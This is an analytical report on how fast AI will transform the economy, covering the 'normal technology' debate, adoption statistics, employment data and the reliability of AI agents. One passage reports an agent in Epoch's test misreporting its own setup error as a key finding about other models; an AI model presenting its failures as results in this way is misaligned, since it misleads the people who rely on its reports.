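The 2026 essay overstates its evidence when it says both predictions are already on their way to failing. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but still trailed superforecasters by about 20%, and projected that they would draw level by mid-2027. Matching individual superforecasters would not mean clearly beating teams with tools. On persuasion, the essay cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, out-argued humans in most one-to-one debates. Participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds,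 so the study is little guide to whether AI could persuade people to harm their own interests. The essay also mentions cases in which chatbots may have encouraged people to harm themselves or others. These cases are a serious concern, but they can't show whether an AI is more persuasive than a skilled human.

Its other examples are stronger evidence against the general claim that AI will far surpass humans in few real tasks. Predicting the shapes of proteins was never mainly a matter of speed, and by the essay's figures humans had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold, an AI system, reached about 90%. Proving theorems is similar, and the case has become much stronger since then with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In both fields, however, a system can easily check or score its attempts. Narayanan and Kapoor should have listed more exceptions than chess, but a longer list may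 still exclude most jobs.

### Slow change can still be abnormal

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that slow adoption tells you about institutions and little about the technology they are adopting. Electricity took decades to reshape the economy, but it complemented human thought, whereas AI imitates it and could eventually do any kind of work. A transformation could begin slowly and still leave people with no other work to move into, which didn't happen after earlier waves of automation.

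This is a good objection to the word "normal" and to any forecast for the very long run, but it has little bearing on the timetable. Narayanan and Kapoor had already partly retreated from the word, writing that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had conveyed their disagreement with the superintelligence view. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) had objected that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. In their restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that normal never meant predictable, since cars and social media also had effects that nobody foresaw. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025.

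Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments count against the speed of change, not its direction. Williams divides the superintelligence view into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams finds no decisive argument against any of them and thinks sceptics must take this into account when societies decide what to do. The sceptics' record is another reason for humility. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

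Williams counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, but the 2025 essay doesn't quite fit that description. It called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, so it disputes where AI is heading as well as how fast.

### Agreeing about the economy, disagreeing about risk

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) calls the original essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI. He notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and the number and wages of radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable, were rising. This fits the normal technology view, but it is weak evidence against the fast scenarios, because *AI 2027* doesn't have robots building factories until 2028. Thompson also takes seriously the possibility that the view is wrong, citing Anthropic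 co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI reaches the threshold of self-improvement by 2028.

Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about risk, and thinks extraordinary government action, including bans on selling some products, may be justified because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't anticipate. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their arguments about jobs and about misuse are separate. Slow adoption by organisations delays AI's economic effects, but attackers don't have to wait for it. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

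Proponents of the "normal technology" account argue for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them. Openly available models are only months behind the best ones, they argue, so restrictions cause only a short delay. They point out that programs that find software flaws at superhuman scale have been free for years and have mostly helped defenders. They don't expect the transition to be smooth, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids as badly defended.

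Their reply depends on resilience, which requires legislators to provide money and agencies to work together, and they say themselves that the American federal government is bad at both. The institutional slowness that delays automation would then delay the defences too, so slow automation of the economy is no assurance that the dangers will arrive slowly.

### How the position has moved

In April 2025, the "normal technology" thesis was supposed to hold however fast AI methods improved. By September, self-improvement appeared in a footnote as a way the thesis might fail. Narayanan (2026) then made this exception part of the thesis itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on 9 July 2026, he argued that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive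 self-improvement.

Narayanan did not expect the exception to apply soon. In the keynote, Narayanan also argued that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, and ended with a vision of "co-superintelligence" between humans and AI. But if self-improvement builds up gradually, as both sides expect, there may never be a discontinuity, and people could disagree for years about whether the exception applies. METR's estimate that AI has already caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic shows how this could happen.

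In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They explained its position with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. STABL takes both seriously, whereas many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. People in the opposite corner from those company heads want to fit AI into existing professions and rules as they are.

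The first item on the new organisation's research agenda is now how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test with newer models. By the team's own standard, a run of accepted papers would be the clearest sign yet that the exception in Narayanan's keynote was close.

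Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more interested in reducing bottlenecks. A common reply to predictions that AI will soon cure most diseases is that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but ask whether trials could be made faster, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations, and whether regulators could change how they work. They also criticise resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. If such reforms succeed, the lags will shorten even without superintelligence. The forecast that these lags will last decades therefore depends partly on political decisions that Narayanan and Kapoor are trying to change.

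## Estimating how fast organisations adopt AI

Anyone can use a new AI model on the day of its release, but a bank or hospital may take years to change how it operates. The delay has several causes, and its length depends on which of them apply in a given industry.

### Where the delay comes from

People first have to learn what AI is good for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed American workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which they did with generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but the share passed 70% in only one occupation in six, and for no single task. So people doing almost the same work differ a great deal in whether they use AI. Experienced users also used it for more tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest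 that learning to use AI takes a one-off effort, which people make where the benefit is obvious before trying it elsewhere. If so, people will keep finding more uses for AI for a while even if the models stop improving.

Reorganising work around a new tool takes longer than starting to use it. The standard example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Edison's first central generating station opened in 1882, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand along the shafts. Many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but changed nothing else, and they gained little. The gains came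 when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the whole factory as a production line. This required different buildings, more autonomy for workers, and new ways of hiring and training, which firms could only work out by experiment.

Offices will probably take less than the forty years that factories took to electrify. Electrification was slowed by the need to build power stations and by owners waiting for serviceable factories to wear out, whereas AI arrives over an internet that already exists. But a company that gives every clerk a chatbot and keeps the same forms, approvals and departments is like the factory owner who only changed the engine. Many firms are still at that stage. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 57% of the American firms that used AI had brought it into three or fewer business functions,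 such as marketing or IT.

Unwritten knowledge slows the redesign further. What an AI learns in one company may not help it in the next, because companies don't like sending sensitive data to outsiders, and the law may forbid it in fields such as health care.

Someone also has to be responsible for mistakes, and checking for them takes time. Epic's sepsis tool did well in tests on past patient records because those records showed which patients doctors were already treating for sepsis. More testing on the same records would have produced the same inflated score, so hospitals had to discover the problem by using the tool, while false alarms overwhelmed their physicians.

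Narayanan and Kapoor think such risks also explain why organisations still use old methods to predict people's behaviour. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts, for example, whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Safety may not be the only reason, since organisations gain little from a complex model if it predicts behaviour hardly any better than a simple one.

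Regulation seems to slow particular uses more than whole sectors. A clinic, for example, can use AI for appointment letters long before it uses AI for diagnosis. Health care is heavily regulated, but 27.6% of its businesses used AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all American businesses, according to Census figures in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the consultancy Kent Applied.

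### Which measure of adoption to use

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. These figures are now out of date, but it still matters whether adoption is measured by the number of users or by hours of use.

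Estimates of how much Americans use AI at work in 2026 range from 2% to 50%. The highest comes from a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, which Tech Newsday reported in *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The lowest comes from a quarterly survey of working-age adults, which the St. Louis Fed summarises in *Does generative AI save time at work?* The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and the programmer Simon Willison charted its results by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

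| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work | 21%, mid-2023 | 50%, February 2026 | Tech Newsday |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2%, third quarter of 2024 | 39.2%, second quarter of 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 17.3%, mid-November 2025 | 25.0%, 1 November 2026 | Kent Applied |
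| The same, firms with 250 or more staff | About 30%, February 2026 | 40.7%, October 2026 | Willison |
| Work hours in which people used generative AI | 4.1%, 2024 | 6.3%, second quarter of 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
| Work hours saved by generative AI | 1.6%, 2024 | 2.2%, second quarter of 2026 | St. Louis Fed |

The 39.2% is not comparable with the 40% from August 2024, so the two figures don't show that adoption has stalled. The older figure counts adults who used AI for any purpose, and the newer one counts workers who used it for their jobs in a single week.

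The share of firms that use AI can mislead because it counts a café as much as a hospital chain. Around the end of 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, but these firms accounted for 32% of employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% with the 41% of workers who used generative AI for work at about the same time. Much of that gap arises because the firms that use AI are larger than average.

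The Census series also has breaks, because the bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. It then asked about any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. In October 2026 it changed the question again, because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". According to a National Academies document, only about one business in ten answered the survey's special AI questions, so small changes in the results may not reflect real changes in adoption.

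Executives report higher adoption, but little effect so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firm in the past three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

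For a forecast about the economy, hours saved is the most useful of these measures because it comes closest to output. It has risen by 0.6 percentage points in under two years. If workers use all the saved time productively, AI is adding about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which would be hard to distinguish from other influences on the statistics. However, the measure relies on people's own estimates, which METR's trials showed can be badly wrong.

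Even with a good measure, a forecast depends on the shape of the curve. The share of hours in which people use AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about seven quarters. It will reach half of all work hours around 2061 if it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year, or around 2035 if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Two data points aren't enough to tell which is right, and many new technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

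### Software engineering, the fastest adopter

Software engineering is the best test so far of what happens after adoption, because the tools are good, programmers adopted them quickly and few regulations restrict their use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue from this case that AI won't cause mass layoffs when it reaches some threshold of ability. They expect most other professions to be even better protected from such layoffs.

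Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineering into three layers. Engineers first decide what to build, which means understanding the problem and agreeing on requirements. Then they write the code. Finally, they deliver it by testing it, fitting it into the existing system and maintaining it. AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to write the code, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models alone won't overcome what resists automation in the other two layers.

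Employment figures seem to support the objections. TPRI, a research group at Boston University, counted a record 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 (TPRI 2026). But case studies found that AI raised each developer's output by 30%, 50% or more. Both findings can be true if cheaper software leads customers to order more of it.

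Narayanan and Kapoor also examined layoffs that companies or journalists had blamed on AI, and found other explanations each time. Block, a payments company, credited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April after an activist investor demanded savings. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using.

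Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if AI played a part. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. This may understate AI's role, since employers fill in the form themselves and may not want to tell the state that they have replaced people with software. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, because firing people destroys the unwritten knowledge that makes AI useful. If so, AI could be reducing the demand for workers without causing many layoffs.

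The hiring data support their argument less well. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which uses payroll records, shows large declines in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 since ChatGPT's release, smaller declines among those slightly older, and growth among the rest. Total employment can therefore rise while the profession becomes harder to enter. This pattern still fits the three layers, since beginners probably do more of the executing and experienced engineers more of the deciding, but it doesn't fit a general claim that software engineers' jobs are safe.

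There are also signs that the outer layers, deciding what to build and delivering it, can shrink. Fortune (2026) describes a team at Yahoo Finance that cut its development cycle from two weeks to 24 hours, with planning in the morning, release by the end of the day and a review at night. Deciding and delivering must have become much faster too. But this is one team's account of its own work on a new product, and a bank replacing its payments system couldn't work that way. Delivery looks easier for AI to speed up than deciding, because a failed test gives it something definite to fix. Deciding what to build depends on what customers and colleagues want, and they may not know until they see it.

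Experience in software suggests that the lag before workers rely on AI differs from the lag before employers need fewer workers. Programmers began to rely on coding agents within a year or two of the agents becoming useful, and some of METR's study participants soon refused to work without them. A large fall in the number of programmers the industry needs, if one is coming, has not happened yet.

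### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

By a simple count, generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. It reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs had reached 20% after three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC cost far more than a chatbot, which is free to try, and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people spent using each. They think AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC by some measures. AI spread faster in nearly all of Alexander's own comparisons.

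Chatbots now have hundreds of millions of users, and AI companies' revenue has grown rapidly. Revenue partly answers the objection about free trials, because few people keep paying for something they have stopped using. But it is still small compared with the whole economy, since every $100 billion of annual AI revenue equals about 0.3% of American GDP. TechInformed reports that five large technology companies made $412 billion of capital investments in 2025, about 1.31% of GDP, but these investments reflect what the sellers expect rather than how much their customers have adopted AI.

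New firms may avoid some of the delay, since they have no existing processes to replace. JPMorganChase tracked small businesses' payments for AI services and found that 10% of those founded in 2025 had paid for one within six months. An older group took more than six years to reach that level, though few such services were available for much of that time. If newcomers built around AI take customers from established firms, an industry can change faster than the typical company in it.

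Alexander's main argument about speed is that people adopt AI before their institutions do. An employee can open a chatbot on a phone while the employer is still writing its policy. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* supports this with its finding that firms whose workers used AI in their tasks accounted for 41% of employment, while firms that used it in a business function accounted for 32%. Some of these workers used AI without their firm having formally adopted it.

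However, the same working paper found that firms were more likely to report AI-related job cuts if they had built AI into many business functions or invested in changing their operations. After controlling for these factors, it found no significant link between workers' own use of AI and job cuts. So workers' own use, the kind of adoption that spreads fastest, seems to change a company least. Alexander is probably right that AI reaches individuals faster than the PC did, but this shortens the learning stage much more than the redesign that follows it.

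### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study or campaign on work, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs.

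The figure compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with the 33.4 million there would be if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend, a shortfall of about 4.5%. It therefore depends on the choice of trend, and the missing workers cannot be identified. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to AI. White-collar employment began to fall five months after ChatGPT appeared, and Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that only 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023.

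Payroll data come closer to isolating AI's effect, because they let researchers compare occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms until June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in less exposed occupations it had grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

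The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms or allowed for interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with tasks. But it shrank when the researchers took education into account, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than their sample does. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

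Studies of graduates have produced different results, partly because they measure different things. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the new graduates most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both findings can be right, because a graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of an office earns less but isn't unemployed.

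Most firms say AI hasn't changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey from the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The survey could miss slower hiring, because a manager might not count a vacancy the firm never advertised as a reduction.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for some office jobs, but the missing 1.5 million doesn't measure that effect. Even if AI had caused the entire shortfall, it would have removed about 4.5% of white-collar jobs in the four years since ChatGPT's release. That would be a serious loss for the people affected, but far from automating most office work.

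### Choosing a lag for a sector

An estimate of the lag starts from the point at which AI can do the work and adds the time for each remaining step. Accounting can serve as an example, with invented durations. A new firm built around AI might need a year to turn the model into a usable service and another year to win customers, so its lag is two years. An established firm might need three more years to reorganise its departments, for a total of five. Trials, insurers and legislators might add another ten years for work that the law reserves for a licensed accountant, bringing the total to fifteen.

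Most sectors contain a mixture of such work. Suppose that 20% of accounting work is in new firms, 50% is in established ones and 30% requires a licence. AI then does 20% of the work after two years, 70% after five and all of it after fifteen. The lag is five years if measured to the point where AI does at least half the work, and fifteen if measured to full adoption. A forecaster who expects AI to plan its own installation should shorten the three years of reorganising, but keep the ten years for the licence unless there is reason to think legislators will act sooner.

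The estimate should come with signs that would show it was wrong. Five years is too long if new accounting firms with very few staff start taking large clients, or if insurers agree to cover accounts that no person has checked. It is too short if more accountants use AI but the hours it saves stay flat, or if after three years the established firms still have the same departments doing the same work. For the economy as a whole, a useful sign is the share of work hours in which people use AI, which has been taking nearly three years to double. If it began to double every year, it would rise from 6.3% to half of all work hours in three years, which would seriously weaken the case for a lag of decades.

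A single quarter's figures are a poor reason to change the estimate. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart, based on the Census survey, in which AI use by large companies appeared to be falling. Willison updated the chart a year later. Because the survey question had changed, the new levels can't be compared with the old ones, but under the new wording, use by the largest firms had risen from about 30% to about 40% in eight months.

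## Testing whether agents are reliable enough to replace workers

A firm that has reorganised itself around AI agents still has to deal with their mistakes, and small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and steps fail independently, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If one error ruins the whole task, the agent would need to get about 99.99% of steps right to finish 99% of 100-step tasks.

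The calculation is too pessimistic if agents correct their own errors. An agent that corrects nine errors out of ten leaves only 0.1% of steps wrong and finishes about 90% of the tasks. But the calculation is too optimistic if steps get harder in longer tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple sums in which each result feeds into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in only 72% when the same chain continued to step 48. Zhao traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The best agents are far more capable than this model and may be affected much less, but the result is a reason not to infer an agent's reliability on long tasks from its record on short ones.

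### From a time horizon to a success rate

METR's time horizons measure success on whole tasks, so they already account for errors that the agent makes and then fixes. METR runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve of its success rate against how long the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%, not the time the agent works, which is usually several times shorter.

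Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these curves in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The longest task an agent can complete with success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5).

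In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Ord's model converts that figure as follows:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task for a 27-hour agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | About 9 hours |
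| 90% | 0.15 | About 4 hours |
| 99% | 1/69 | About 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | About 2 minutes |

The gap between 27 hours and 23 minutes is about six doublings. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, so the 99% horizon would have reached any given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon. METR's latest estimate is a doubling every 3.6 months, which shortens the delay to 22 months. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, would take another year. If the trend holds at high success rates, as METR expects, unreliability delays a fast timetable by a few years at most.

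### How well METR's results fit the model

The model fits the data only roughly. It predicts that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that they were four to six times shorter. At the measured ratios, the 27-hour agent's 80% horizon would be between four and a half and seven hours.

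Repeated attempts at the same task fit the model much worse. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt were a coin toss, all six would succeed or all six would fail on only 3% of tasks. So whether the agent succeeds depends heavily on something about the task other than its length.

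Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his essay, because some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, so an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, so it has a 10% chance. Its average success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks, while a constant rate would give 25% on two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which matches METR's results, and the 99% horizon is 1/119 of the 50% horizon. The same mix of tasks would reduce the 27-hour agent's 99% horizon from 23 minutes to about 14.

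Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. Zhao proves that METR's curves cannot show whether this is true, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. If the mixture explains the data, an agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works, and an employer gains most by finding out which tasks are easy.

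Length is an especially poor guide to how hard short tasks are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A firm therefore can't count on making an agent reliable by splitting half-hour jobs into five-minute ones.

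The 27 hours is also uncertain because it depends on how long people took to do the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

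METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Employers also need many trials to confirm that an agent is highly reliable. If an agent succeeds six times in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 1%.

### When it pays to hand over a task

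Many tasks don't need 99% reliability. A firm gains by handing a task to an agent when

saving > cost of checking + failure rate × cost of a failure

The saving is what the worker would have cost minus what the agent costs. The failure rate includes only errors that get past the check.

The first example uses invented prices and a cheap error. An online shop pays a writer $20 for each product description, and an agent would cost $1, saving $19. Skimming the text costs $2, and a bad description that gets through costs $30 in complaints and rewriting. The agent is worth using as long as fewer than 57% of its descriptions are bad ((19 − 2)/30). If 20% are bad, the shop still saves an average of $11 per description.

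Now suppose that an accountant charges $210 for a tax filing that takes two and a half hours, and an agent would cost $10. Using the agent saves $200 and checking its work costs $50, but each missed error costs $50,000. The agent therefore saves money on average only if the failure rate after checking is below 0.3% (150/50,000). In Ord's model, a 27-hour agent fails on about 6% of tasks this long, so the check would have to catch 95% of the bad filings. At the accountant's rate, $50 buys about 35 minutes of checking, which may not be enough.

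The same agent could therefore replace the writer years before it replaced the accountant. A scenario with a single date for automating office work holds only if serious errors are rare or something other than a person can catch them.

### Agents on real work

Agents have improved very quickly at freelance projects. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the briefs from 240 projects in 23 fields that clients had paid professionals to do. Evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

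At a 41.3% success rate, a client would get unacceptable work almost six times out of ten. An agent can still be worth trying if bad work is easy to recognise. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, while running an agent and inspecting its work costs $40. A client who tries the agent first and hires the professional only when it fails saves about $208 per project on average. Professionals would lose about two fifths of these jobs, but the client would still need them for the rest.

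Epoch AI, a research group, tested agents on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in five areas including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, received about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

In the October round, the two leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean 65% of the work is ready to automate, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a manager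 who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it.

By November the leader had improved considerably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 82%, 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models worked at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. A 17-point rise that automates no tasks is what one would expect if the last few criteria are the hard ones, which also means that several tasks could reach that standard at about the same time. Epoch has already removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Its staff now partly automate that step.

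Agents have been less reliable in AI companies' internal records than in METR's tests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. In Ord's model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon should finish about 93% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents may have had shorter horizons, but METR also gives reasons to expect agents to do worse on company work than on its tests. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and their lengths are based on how long they take people who are new to the project. An experienced employee may get far more done in three hours than a newcomer would.

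In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that 80% horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's in-house data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the benchmark horizons are extrapolated from Epoch's index rather than measured by METR, and some tasks that employees delegate may be impossible for anyone. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, agents will take much longer to reach 99% on real work than the 22-month delay calculated above.

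### Failures that nobody notices

An employer can't predict how an agent will behave from its success rate alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four parts: how consistent an agent's results are when it repeats a task, how well it copes with small changes in conditions, how predictable its failures are, and how much harm they do. In the paper's tests of 14 models, reliability had improved only slightly despite large gains in capability. Those models are now old, but the distinction between capability and reliability still matters when deciding whether an agent can replace a worker. An agent that fails on 5% of tasks but flags most of those failures is much cheaper to supervise than one that fails on 2% without warning.

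Chatbots seem to fail often in ordinary conversations without users pointing it out. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It classified 63% as involving some kind of failure, and in 79% of those, the user gave no open sign that anything had gone wrong. In typical cases, the chatbot gave a confident wrong answer that the user accepted, or a plausible answer to a question the user hadn't asked.

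The 79% figure probably overstates how often people fail to notice errors. In most of these conversations the user wrote only one message, so someone who spotted the error and left would count as not having reacted. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions. These models failed much less often, and most of their failures were still invisible, but no real user saw the new answers, so this is weak evidence of what people would notice today. A firm that relies on complaints to find its agents' errors will still miss many of them, so it will underestimate the failure rate in the threshold and may automate too early.

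### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are the longest-running example of machines that could do a job long before people could depend on them. In 2005 a Stanford University car drove itself 132 miles through the Mojave desert to win a race held by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless ride service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By February 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, still a tiny fraction of the country's car journeys.

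Self-driving cars that did well in demonstrations were still far from dependable enough to run as a service, because rare mistakes add up over many rides. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. It would complete 99.9% of ten-mile trips safely, and a passenger could ride in it every day for a year without seeing anything go wrong. But a company that gave 400,000 of these rides a week would have about 400 dangerous mistakes each week.

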